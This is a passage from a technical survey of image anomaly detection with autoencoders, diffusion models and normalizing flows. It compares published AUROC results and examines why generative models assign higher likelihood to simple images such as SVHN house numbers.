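| ShanghaiTech | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |

The full version of MemAE improved every result, but by less than 0.04. Part of the gain may not require a memory, since a plain autoencoder with a penalty on large codes scored 0.929 on UCSD-Ped2, the same as MemAE without sparsity. A method that predicts the next video frame outperformed MemAE on all three video datasets.

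MemAE remained a weak detector on CIFAR-10. Yamaç and colleagues list an average AUROC of 0.585 for it, with results below 0.5 when the normal class was cars, horses or trucks. Bouman and Heskes add that the memory makes the network harder to train and much worse at reconstruction in general.

### Raising the error on likely mistakes

Normalized autoencoders, which Yoon, Noh and Park introduced in *Autoencoding under Normalization Constraints* (2021), act on the inputs that the network wrongly rebuilds well. They convert the reconstruction error $E(x)$ into a density:

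$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx.$$

Training maximises the likelihood of the normal data, which moves the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\nabla_\theta E(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\nabla_\theta E(x)].$$

The average over the data lowers the error on normal inputs, as in ordinary training. The average over $p$ raises the error on samples from the model's own density, which the network currently reconstructs well. If the samples include anomalies, the network learns to reconstruct them badly.

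Normalization gives reconstruction error the constraint it otherwise lacks, because $p(x)$ must integrate to one. But sampling from this density is difficult, and training can correct only the blind spots that the sampling reaches. The error also ranks inputs exactly as $p(x)$ does, and other models trained to maximise likelihood have assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs. Normalization therefore can't guarantee that anomalies will have high errors. Bouman and Heskes cite the method as an example of constraining reconstruction beyond the normal data, but neither they nor Yamaç and colleagues tested it.

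Yamaç and colleagues' own remedy, Push and Pull, replaces the model's samples with altered copies of normal inputs. For images, the alterations include pasting patches elsewhere and shuffling parts. Given an altered copy, the network must output something close to the original and at least a set distance from the copy. That distance grows with the size of the alteration. Setting it to zero leaves only the task of restoring the original, much as in a denoising autoencoder, so the researchers could measure the two parts separately:

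| Dataset | AUROC, plain autoencoder | AUROC, restoring only | AUROC, Push and Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.686 |

On MNIST and FashionMNIST, most of the gain came from learning to restore altered images, while on CIFAR-10 nearly all of it came from the required distance. The largest improvement was on damaged photographs, where the average AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.929. The training alterations in that test included blur and noise, so the results on those two kinds of damage are less surprising. They did not include rain or underwater conditions, on which the method scored 0.946 and 0.967.

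The method depends on choosing alterations that resemble future anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues used different alterations for different datasets. They chose the distance setting using validation data, which included anomalies for the datasets in the table. On CIFAR-100, adding a second stage raised the average only to 0.689, compared with 0.787 for a detector that learns to recognise which geometric transformation an image has undergone.

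## Tests of diffusion-model scores on ordinary outliers

Users can choose a diffusion model's noise level at test time, whereas designers must fix an autoencoder's bottleneck before training. Researchers have tested both the diffusion model's reconstruction error at the chosen noise level and its likelihood estimates as novelty scores.

### Likelihood and denoising error

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, set out two standard ways to estimate a diffusion model's likelihood. One is the training bound. If $\hat\epsilon(x_t, t)$ is the network's prediction of the noise in $x_t = a_t x + b_t \epsilon$, then

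$$\log p(x) \ge C - \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T w(t)\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_t, t)\|^2\big]\,dt.$$

The weight $w(t)$ is the rate at which the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio $a_t^2/b_t^2$ falls as $t$ rises, and $C$ is nearly the same for every image. An image therefore scores highly when the network accurately predicts the noise added to it.

The other way uses the probability-flow equation, which carries an image to pure noise along a smooth path with no randomness:

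$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = v(x_t, t) = f(t)\,x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}g(t)^2\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t).$$

The noise schedule determines $f$ and $g$, and the network supplies an estimate of the gradient. The equation acts like a normalizing flow with infinitely many thin layers, so the log-density follows from a change of variables:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \mathrm{div}\,v(x_t, t)\,dt.$$

The divergence plays the same part here as the log-determinant does in Glow.

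Denoising error is closely related to the training bound. The network's one-step reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (x_t - b_t\hat\epsilon)/a_t$, so its squared error is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \frac{b_t^2}{a_t^2}\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon\|^2.$$

The two scores add up the same prediction errors with different weights. If the network predicts the noise more accurately in outliers than in training data at every noise level, both scores will rank the outliers as more normal. This exact relationship no longer holds if the detector rebuilds an image in many small steps or measures its error other than pixel by pixel.

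### Rebuilding from many noise levels

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) used noise as an adjustable bottleneck in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*. A little noise leaves most of the image intact, so the network can rebuild almost anything. Full noise erases the image, and the network generates an unrelated one. At levels in between, the network fills in the lost detail from what it learned in training, which should work better for normal images.

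No single level suits every pair of datasets. When Graham and colleagues rebuilt images from noise level 250 out of 1,000 and measured pixel error, a model trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.904. At level 500, this fell to 0.748. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC rose from 0.378 to 0.510. Their detector therefore combines many levels:

1. It adds noise to the test image at 100 evenly spaced levels, from 10 to 1,000.
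2. The network removes the noise step by step from each starting level, which gives 100 reconstructions. A fast sampler that skips most steps reduces the work from 50,500 network evaluations to 5,050.
3. The detector compares each reconstruction with the original in two ways. One is the mean squared pixel error. The other is LPIPS, the distance between the features that a separate image classifier, AlexNet, extracts from the two images.
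4. It converts each of the 200 measurements into a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for held-out normal images at the same level.
5. It averages the 200 Z-scores, and a high average signals novelty.

The researchers tested this on 15 pairs of datasets, some of which used flipped copies of the normal images as outliers. The table gives AUROCs for seven of the pairs, including results with only one of the two error measures.

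| Trained on / outliers | Glow likelihood | Autoencoder | Diffusion, pixel error | Diffusion, LPIPS | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.085 | 0.750 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.523 | 0.753 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.674 | 0.421 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
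| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 / upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.632 |

The combined score had the best average rank of the nine methods compared. It beat density-of-states estimation, the strongest corrected likelihood score among them, on 13 of the 15 pairs.

But the adjustable bottleneck alone did not fix the failure on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Pixel error still ranked house numbers as slightly more normal than photographs. The method succeeded because of LPIPS, which uses features that AlexNet learned from other images. With CelebA as the outliers, LPIPS was at chance and pixel error did better. A user who has only normal images can't tell which measure will work, so averaging the two is sensible.

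Averaging over noise levels is also a compromise. The user no longer has to pick a bottleneck, but the best one still depends on the outliers. When Graham and colleagues used only levels up to 200, the AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.697 for MNIST and from 0.685 to 0.456 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. For a model of house numbers, however, the AUROC for detecting upside-down ones rose from 0.582 to 0.627.

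On MedNIST, a collection of six kinds of medical scan, the detector's AUROC was never below 0.993 when each kind in turn was the normal class and the other five were outliers. Glow's likelihood scored only 0.549 when chest X-rays at 64 by 64 pixels were the normal class. But these outliers differ greatly from the normal scans. A hospital would also need to catch unusual scans of the right body part, which this test does not include.

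Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, compared denoising error with average image brightness as outlier scores. They used a diffusion model trained on 8,000 cloud-free satellite images and treated images with more than 10% cloud cover as outliers. Pixel error after one denoising step had an AUROC of 0.851, while average brightness had an AUROC of 0.883. Denoising error had the lower false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, 29.1% against 41.6%. Clouds are bright, so this test provides little evidence about outliers that no such simple feature identifies.

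Le Bellier and Audebert also proposed ODEED, which uses the probability-flow equation to carry an image part of the way to noise and back, then measures how far the result is from the original. The equation is reversible, so an exact solver would recover every image perfectly, including outliers. The score therefore depends on the numerical solver's accumulated errors, not on information lost to noise. They report that ODEED outperformed their other detectors at recognising images of floods.

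### Cartoons and blurred photographs

Karczewski and colleagues investigated which images a diffusion model considers most probable. Their sampler generates a partly denoised image in the usual way, down to a chosen noise level, and then follows

$$\frac{dy_s}{ds} = f(s)\,y_s - g(s)^2\,\nabla \log p_s(y_s)$$

down to a clean image. This is the standard denoising equation without its random term. For Gaussian data it leads almost exactly to the most probable clean version of the noisy image. For photographs it is only an approximation, but it worked well in practice. On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared the result with 512 ordinary samples denoised from the same starting image. At every noise level they tried, the sampler's image was more probable than all 512.

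Switching to the new equation at a low noise level produced blurry pictures, at a moderate level flat, cartoon-like drawings, and at a high level nearly blank images. Models of faces, churches and ImageNet photographs all gave these images higher likelihood than ordinary samples, although the researchers report that the training sets contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling practically never produces such images, which fits the idea that the typical set excludes the densest points.

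The cartoons came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a detector would receive such images. Blur, however, is a common defect. The researchers blurred each of 192 test photographs of faces at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. A threshold that rejects unlikely images would therefore accept a badly blurred face more readily than a sharp one.

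They also measured how much information each image contained by compressing it as a PNG file, a lossless format in which plainer images take up less space. Images with smaller files tended to have higher likelihood, with a correlation of 97%. The test used 1,344 images, of which six in seven were artificially blurred. Blurring changes likelihood and file size together over a wide range, so the correlation among unaltered photographs could be considerably weaker.

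Diffusion likelihood has detected ordinary outliers poorly, though it has not always ranked them above normal data. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) lists results for diffusion likelihood on 12 pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, with each dataset serving as normal data against the other three. The mean AUROC was 0.584. The AUROC was 0.545 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where Glow's likelihood fails badly, but only 0.635 with the two swapped, where Glow's likelihood is nearly perfect.

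### Outliers with low denoising error

Javid and colleagues mainly study denoising error and how to supplement it. They measured pixel error after a single denoising step at five fairly low noise levels, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.704 on the 12 pairs. The score was strongly inverted on two pairs, both with SVHN as the outliers, because the denoiser rebuilt house numbers more accurately than the photographs it had learned from. The AUROC was 0.148 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.122 for one trained on CIFAR-100.

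To find out why, they trained another denoiser on SVHN. Its errors on house numbers were smaller than the CIFAR denoisers' errors on their own photographs, so house numbers are easier to denoise. The CIFAR denoisers' errors on house numbers were larger than the SVHN denoiser's because of the mismatch with their training data, but this increase closed only 18% to 51% of the gap. For example, if the average error were 10 for a CIFAR denoiser on photographs and 6 for the SVHN denoiser on house numbers, the CIFAR denoiser's error on house numbers would be between about 6.7 and 8.0, still below 10.

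The combined detector of Graham and colleagues can fail in the same way. In their test, it separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.979. But when Javid and colleagues tested it with 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs as the normal data, its AUROC against SVHN was 0.208. Averaging over noise levels therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will avoid inversion on a more varied training set.

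### Adding feature sensitivity

Javid and colleagues propose DUO, a detector that combines denoising error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in its input. They reason that a noisy outlier may resemble several kinds of normal image about equally. The network's output can then average over these possibilities and look accurate, while its internal features still react sharply to a small change towards one of them.

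To measure this, DUO adds noise to the image and then moves the noisy image a short distance $\delta$ back and forth along each of 32 random directions $v_j$. It records how much the features $\phi$ at one layer change:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi(x_t + \delta v_j) - \phi(x_t - \delta v_j)}{2\delta}.$$

It computes the matrix $C = \frac{1}{32}\sum_j r_j r_j^\top$ from the 32 responses and adds up its three largest eigenvalues, which measure the strongest patterns of response. A high total signals novelty.

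DUO sets itself up using only normal images. It rotates and flips them to create artificial outliers, then picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered copies from the originals. It uses the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among normal images, relative to its average. Finally, it standardizes both scores on normal data and takes a weighted average,

$$S(x) = \gamma z_R(x) + (1 - \gamma) z_J(x),$$

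where $z_R$ is the denoising error and $z_J$ the sensitivity. The weight $\gamma$ depends on how the two scores correlate on normal images and how much each one shifts on the rotated and flipped copies. It ranged from 0.206 for the CIFAR-10 model to 0.507 for the CelebA model.

| Trained on / outliers | AUROC, denoising error | AUROC, sensitivity | AUROC, DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
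| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| Mean of all 12 pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

Sensitivity corrected both strong inversions, and most of the improvement over denoising error came from sensitivity alone. Combining the scores helped on average, but it made detection worse for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where denoising error was misleading. When the same model was tested with CelebA as the outliers, denoising error was the better score, but DUO gave it too little weight.

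Javid and colleagues also used real outliers to choose the layer and noise levels, which raised the mean to 0.920. For the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN models, these outliers were CelebA images. All of the net gain came from the three pairs in which CelebA also supplied the test outliers, so the tuning did not make the detector better in general. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CelebA rose from 0.544 to 0.769, while the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN fell slightly.

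### Inpainting, diffusion paths and other scores

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with several other diffusion scores. LMD (Liu et al., 2023) hides parts of the image, uses the diffusion model to fill them in, and measures how much the result differs from the original. DiffPath (Heng et al., 2024) follows an image along its path to noise and measures the path's shape. DiffPathV2 is a 2025 successor to DiffPath.

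Three competing methods date from 2026. EigenScore estimates how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image. GEPC checks whether the denoiser's output changes consistently when the image is transformed, for example by rotation. SCOPED combines the gradient and curvature of the log-density.

| Score | Mean AUROC, 12 pairs | AUROC, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Lowest AUROC on any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
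| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.544 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.427 |
| Graham and colleagues | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.462 |
| DiffPathV2 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.483 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.328 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 0.750 | 0.427 |
| LMD | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.569 |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.446 |
| Likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.480 |

DUO's mean AUROC is about 0.06 higher than EigenScore's. But LMD has the highest AUROC on its worst pair, and DUO and LMD are the only scores in the table that stay above 0.5 on every pair. Each AUROC comes from only 500 normal images and 500 outliers, which gives a standard error of nearly 0.02 for values around 0.65. DUO's lead over EigenScore on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, 0.657 to 0.642, could therefore easily be chance.

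The comparison may also be unfair to some rivals. Javid and colleagues list 350 network evaluations per image for Graham and colleagues' method, which originally used 5,050. Graham and colleagues found that cutting the evaluations to 343 lowered their AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.685 to 0.611. DiffPath used one model, trained on CelebA, for every pair. Its worst result came with SVHN as the normal data and CelebA, the model's training data, as the outliers.

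The ranking of the methods depends on the outliers. With ImageNet as the normal data, DUO scored 0.952 against SVHN and 0.813 against textures, while LMD scored 0.901 and 0.486. When the normal data were high-resolution human faces and the outliers were animal faces, DUO reached 0.999 and EigenScore only 0.532. But DiffPath was better than DUO at separating both CIFAR datasets from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995 compared with 0.952 and 0.855.

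Running times vary even more than accuracy. On the same graphics processor, LMD took 191 seconds per image, EigenScore 9.5, the method of Graham and colleagues 3.6, and DUO 0.28.

Neither Graham and colleagues nor Javid and colleagues tested inputs crafted to fool the scores, so their results do not measure how well the scores withstand attack. Their outliers came from existing datasets or, in some of Graham and colleagues' tests, from flipping normal images.

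## Controlled experiments on what raises an image's likelihood

Images of house numbers have lower contrast and larger smooth areas than the photographs in CIFAR-10, and their subjects are different. Comparing the two datasets can't show which of these differences gives house numbers their higher likelihood, so researchers have altered the images, the networks and the training data separately.

### Contrast

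Nalisnick and colleagues attributed SVHN's advantage to its lower pixel variance, which is about 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.062 for CIFAR-10. Their argument treats the two datasets as having the same average image $x_0$. Suppose that the log-density peaks at $x_0$ and falls away from it like a parabola. If correlations between pixels play no part, the average log-likelihood of a dataset centred on $x_0$ is

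$$\log p(x_0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of pixel value $i$ and $c_i > 0$ measures how sharply the log-density curves in that direction. A dataset with lower variance then scores higher, whatever its images depict.

One test of whether low contrast raises likelihood is "graying", which lowers an image's contrast by moving every pixel value towards 128, the middle of the range, and leaves every shape in place. Graying raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. But it also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes each pixel easier to predict from the ones around it, so the experiment can't show which of the two changes raised the likelihood.

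*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) added faint random noise to SVHN images. The noise barely changed their pixel variance, which rose from 0.05023 to 0.05027 and stayed well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. But under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered their likelihood from above that of CIFAR-10 images to below it. Low variance alone therefore can't explain why the original SVHN images had the higher likelihood.

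Lu and colleagues give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the tiny rise in pixel variance implies that 0.0064 was its standard deviation, or about 1.6 grey levels out of 255. Their conclusion holds either way, because SVHN would still have had the lower variance. Independent noise of 1.6 grey levels takes at least 2.75 bits per value to encode under any model, more than the 2.39 bits that Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow needed for clean SVHN images. So the noise makes the pixels much harder to predict, even though it hardly affects contrast.

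### Complexity and file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed that likelihood mainly reflects an image's complexity, the amount of information needed to describe it. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored twelve sets of images, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels. PixelCNN++ gave the highest average likelihood to images of a single colour, followed by Omniglot characters, MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN. CIFAR-10 came sixth, ahead of faces, more varied photographs and traffic signs, and random noise came last.

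No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest possible description of an image, so Serrà and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing each image without loss and measuring the file. They then correlated file size with log-likelihood across all the datasets:

| File format | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST | PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST |
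|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | −0.94 | −0.96 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| JPEG2000 | −0.90 | −0.94 | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| FLIF | −0.90 | −0.94 | −0.77 | −0.78 |

These correlations cover everything from blank images to pure noise, and such extremes tend to inflate a correlation. A more informative comparison uses file size by itself as the novelty score, with larger files counting as more novel. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it gave these AUROCs:

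| Outliers | PNG file size | Glow likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| Traffic signs | 0.356 | 0.609 |
| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.621 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 | 0.582 |

On the plain datasets, the trained Glow was hardly better than file size, which requires no training. It did noticeably better on faces and traffic signs, so its likelihood contains some information about the training set. Serrà and colleagues propose subtracting the file size from the likelihood score to bring out this information.

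Complexity also explains why likelihood inversion occurs in only one direction, because simpler images would score higher whichever of the two datasets the model was trained on.

Serrà and colleagues also changed complexity directly by averaging the pixels of random-noise images in square blocks and enlarging the result to the original size. As the blocks grew from one pixel to the whole image, the likelihood rose steadily. They attribute this to complexity, but averaging blocks of $k$ by $k$ random values also divides their standard deviation by $k$. Contrast therefore fell along with complexity, and with the largest blocks every image was close to uniform mid-grey.

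Karczewski and colleagues blurred real photographs of faces and found that every increase in blur raised their likelihood under a diffusion model. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) attributes the effect of complexity to the terms of the diffusion bound that come from low noise levels. At those levels most of the fine detail survives, and the network has to tell it apart from the noise, which is easier when the image has little detail.

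### Why a smooth image costs few bits

Suppose that a next-pixel predictor, fitted to photographs, gives the highest probability to a repeat of the previous grey value and halves the probability for every 4 levels of difference. The probability of a step of $d$ levels is then

$$P(d) = \frac{2^{-|d|/4}}{11.57},$$

where 11.57 makes the probabilities sum to one. The cost of a pixel is $-\log_2 P(d) = 3.53 + |d|/4$ bits.

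A smooth strip of pixels has the values 120, 121, 121, 122, 123, 123 and 124, and a busy strip has the values 120, 128, 124, 133, 129, 121 and 124. The sizes of the six steps between pixels add up to 4 levels in the smooth strip and 36 in the busy one. Encoding the pixels after the first therefore takes $6 \times 3.53 + 1 = 22.2$ bits for the smooth strip and $6 \times 3.53 + 9 = 30.2$ bits for the busy one.

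The busy strip is more typical of the training photographs. Its average step is 6 levels, close to the average of about 5.7 that a predictor with this spread fits. It still gets a lower likelihood, because even the best prediction leaves a lot of uncertainty about each pixel.

A real network can also learn from the skies and walls in photographs to make a narrower prediction where the preceding pixels are alike. If it halves the probability for each level of difference, a pixel takes $1.58 + |d|$ bits and the smooth strip only 13.5. The same narrow prediction would raise the busy strip to 45.5 bits, so the network keeps the wider prediction there. The calculation is the same whether a strip comes from a truck or a house number.

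### Models that see only nearby pixels

If likelihood depends mostly on such local predictions, a model that can't represent whole objects should give nearly the same scores as one that can. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) had proposed that low-level features shared by all natural images dominate the likelihood. They compared pixels with the average of their surroundings, and compared models trained on small patches with models trained on full images. In their view, raw likelihood detects outliers well only when an additional training loss lowers it for images with unfamiliar high-level features.

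Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by restricting what an autoregressive model could see. In their local model, the prediction for each pixel depends on at most 24 earlier pixels: three to its left and seven in each of the three rows above. Its samples have plausible textures but no recognisable objects. They compared its bits per dimension with those of an ordinary PixelCNN:

| Trained on | Test images | Full model | Local model |
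|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The local model and the full model gave house numbers exactly the same average log-likelihood. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the full model's wider view reduced the code length by 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per image. But the full model needed about 3,000 fewer bits for a house number than for a photograph, so the gain from learning larger structures was far too small to make photographs more likely than house numbers.

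For the greyscale images, the full network was also deeper than the local one, so the two differed in more than window size. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the window within the local model as well. Widening it from two pixels in each direction to five slightly improved the prediction of FashionMNIST's clothing images, from 2.93 to 2.88 bits per dimension, but slightly worsened that of MNIST's digits, from 1.48 to 1.51.

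### Coupling layers

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows also learn local pixel correlations, along with a general way of turning images into latent vectors that is not specific to the training set. Coupling layers make this possible, because they can use the pixels they copy to predict the neighbouring ones. If the prediction for a pixel $x$ is $m$ and its typical error is $s$, the layer can shift and scale the pixel to

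$$y = \frac{x - m}{s},$$

which has about the spread that the Gaussian latent distribution requires. The scaling adds $-\log_2 s$ bits to the log-determinant, so halving the error adds one bit of log-likelihood for that pixel. Smooth images have small errors and therefore large log-determinants.

Measurements on Glow agree with this account. Nalisnick and colleagues split the likelihood into its two terms and found that SVHN had a slightly lower latent density than CIFAR-10 but a clearly higher log-determinant. Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 test images by their likelihood under Glow and by each term separately. The likelihood ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9975 with the log-determinant ranking and 0.588 with the latent density ranking, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

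The inversion persists even when the log-determinant is the same for every image. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by training a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, and SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Smooth images can still gain likelihood in this model because their small prediction errors leave the latent values closer to zero, where the Gaussian density is highest.

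Kirichenko and colleagues had more success by making local prediction harder. They changed which pixels the layers copy and added a bottleneck to the small networks that compute the shift and scale. These changes pushed the flow towards learning the content of its training images and improved its outlier detection. Kirichenko and colleagues also conclude that the properties that let a flow generate realistic images can make it a worse detector.

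### The latent distribution

Flows and VAEs also depend on the simple distribution that the designer chooses for the latent vector. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) replaced the usual single Gaussian with a mixture of several Gaussians placed far apart. They reasoned that a smooth mapping from a single Gaussian to data in separate groups must leave some density between the groups.

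They first trained small flows on two clusters of points in a plane and tested them on outliers packed tightly into the gap between the clusters. With a single Gaussian, the outliers' average log-likelihood was −4.87, not far below the −3.25 for normal points. With two Gaussians, the outliers' average fell to −40.11.

They then trained models on the trousers and sneakers in FashionMNIST, using the labels to assign each class to its own Gaussian. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, for which a higher figure is better:

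| Latent distribution | Trained on | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | Trousers and sneakers | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| One Gaussian | Trousers | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| One Gaussian | Sneakers | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Two Gaussians | Trousers and sneakers | 2,822 | 2,680 |

The models trained on a single class show that simpler training data did not cause most of the effect. Separating the classes pushed the digits into unlikely parts of the latent space, and both models with two Gaussians correctly gave the digits low likelihood.

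This worked much less well on photographs. Kamoi and Kobayashi found even a single CIFAR-10 class too varied, so they used one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. The mixture lowered the likelihood of SVHN house numbers, but only to a limited extent with Glow, and their latent codes stayed close to those of the photographs. The choice of latent distribution can therefore outweigh local statistics when the normal data form a few compact groups, but most photograph collections don't form such groups.

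### Retraining on the least likely images

A network might assign higher likelihood to smooth images because its training set contained many of them. Lu and colleagues tested this by retraining networks without smooth images. They mainly studied how models rank images within CIFAR-10's test set, so the ranking does not depend on differences between two datasets.

They compared Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model and iGPT, which predicts pixels in sequence with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They also included DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learn features from unlabelled images and do not define a likelihood. For these two, they generalised the formula for flows:

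$$\log \hat{p}(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \sum_i \log \lambda_i(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector, $p_0$ is a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and the singular values $\lambda_i$ measure how much the network stretches space around $x$ in different directions. The result ranks inputs but may not integrate to one, as a true density must.

They compared the rankings with two measures of simplicity. One was the size of the image as a JPEG file, and the other was the total difference between neighbouring pixels. Positive correlations mean that simpler images rank as more likely:

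| Network | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | Correlation with pixel-difference simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The rankings from PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model had a correlation of 0.89. The two models differed in architecture, training data and method of estimating likelihood. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet and received enlarged copies of the CIFAR-10 images.

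For the retraining test, Lu and colleagues used each trained model to find the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest likelihood, which were also the most complex. They trained a new network of the same kind on those images alone, and another on only the least likely image. Glow, PixelCNN++ and iGPT all picked the same image as the least likely. The table gives the correlation between each new ranking of the test set and the original one, measured at two points in training:

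| Network | Untrained | Trained on the least likely 10% | Trained on one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 |
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 and 0.13 |

Networks trained only on the most complex photographs still ranked simple ones as more likely, so an abundance of simple training images cannot explain the preference. Glow and iGPT produced largely the same ranking when trained on a single image. PixelCNN++ instead favoured images that resembled the training image in colour and texture, which Lu and colleagues suspect is a form of overfitting.

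They stress that the training data for the retrained models contained none of the simple images that those models came to rate as more likely. This is true of whole images, but even a cluttered photograph has some patches in which neighbouring pixels are alike. One CIFAR-10 image gives a next-pixel predictor 3,072 values to learn from, which may be enough to learn that neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

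DINOv2 was the main exception. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 was unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.02, and only moderately similar to I-JEPA's, at 0.42. Lu and colleagues suggest that enlarging the small images to DINOv2's much higher input resolution, together with some bias in the network, disrupted its ranking. On larger ImageNet photographs of eagles, DINOv2's ranking had correlations of about 0.54 to 0.57 with those of I-JEPA and the diffusion model, and all three had correlations of 0.51 to 0.66 with JPEG simplicity. This supports their explanation, but they did not test DINOv2 on other small images.

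### Architecture, data or estimator

Architecture cannot fully explain why these models assign higher likelihood to simple images. Before training, iGPT and PixelCNN++ had no such bias, and iGPT developed one despite having no convolutions or coupling layers. Glow, however, had about half of its final bias before training. Changes to the architecture can also weaken the bias, as Kirichenko and colleagues' modified layers did. Just and Ghosal's single Gaussian and masked flows even ranked SVHN correctly, so training a model to maximise likelihood does not always make it assign higher likelihood to house numbers.

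The choice of training photographs seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues trained the same local model on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size, and compared both versions with FLIF, a general-purpose image compressor. The table gives the bits per dimension for four test sets:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIF | 2.93 | 4.19 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
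| Local model trained on CIFAR-10 | 2.13 | 3.25 | 3.35 | 4.02 |
| Local model trained on ImageNet | 2.21 | 3.51 | 3.43 | 3.82 |

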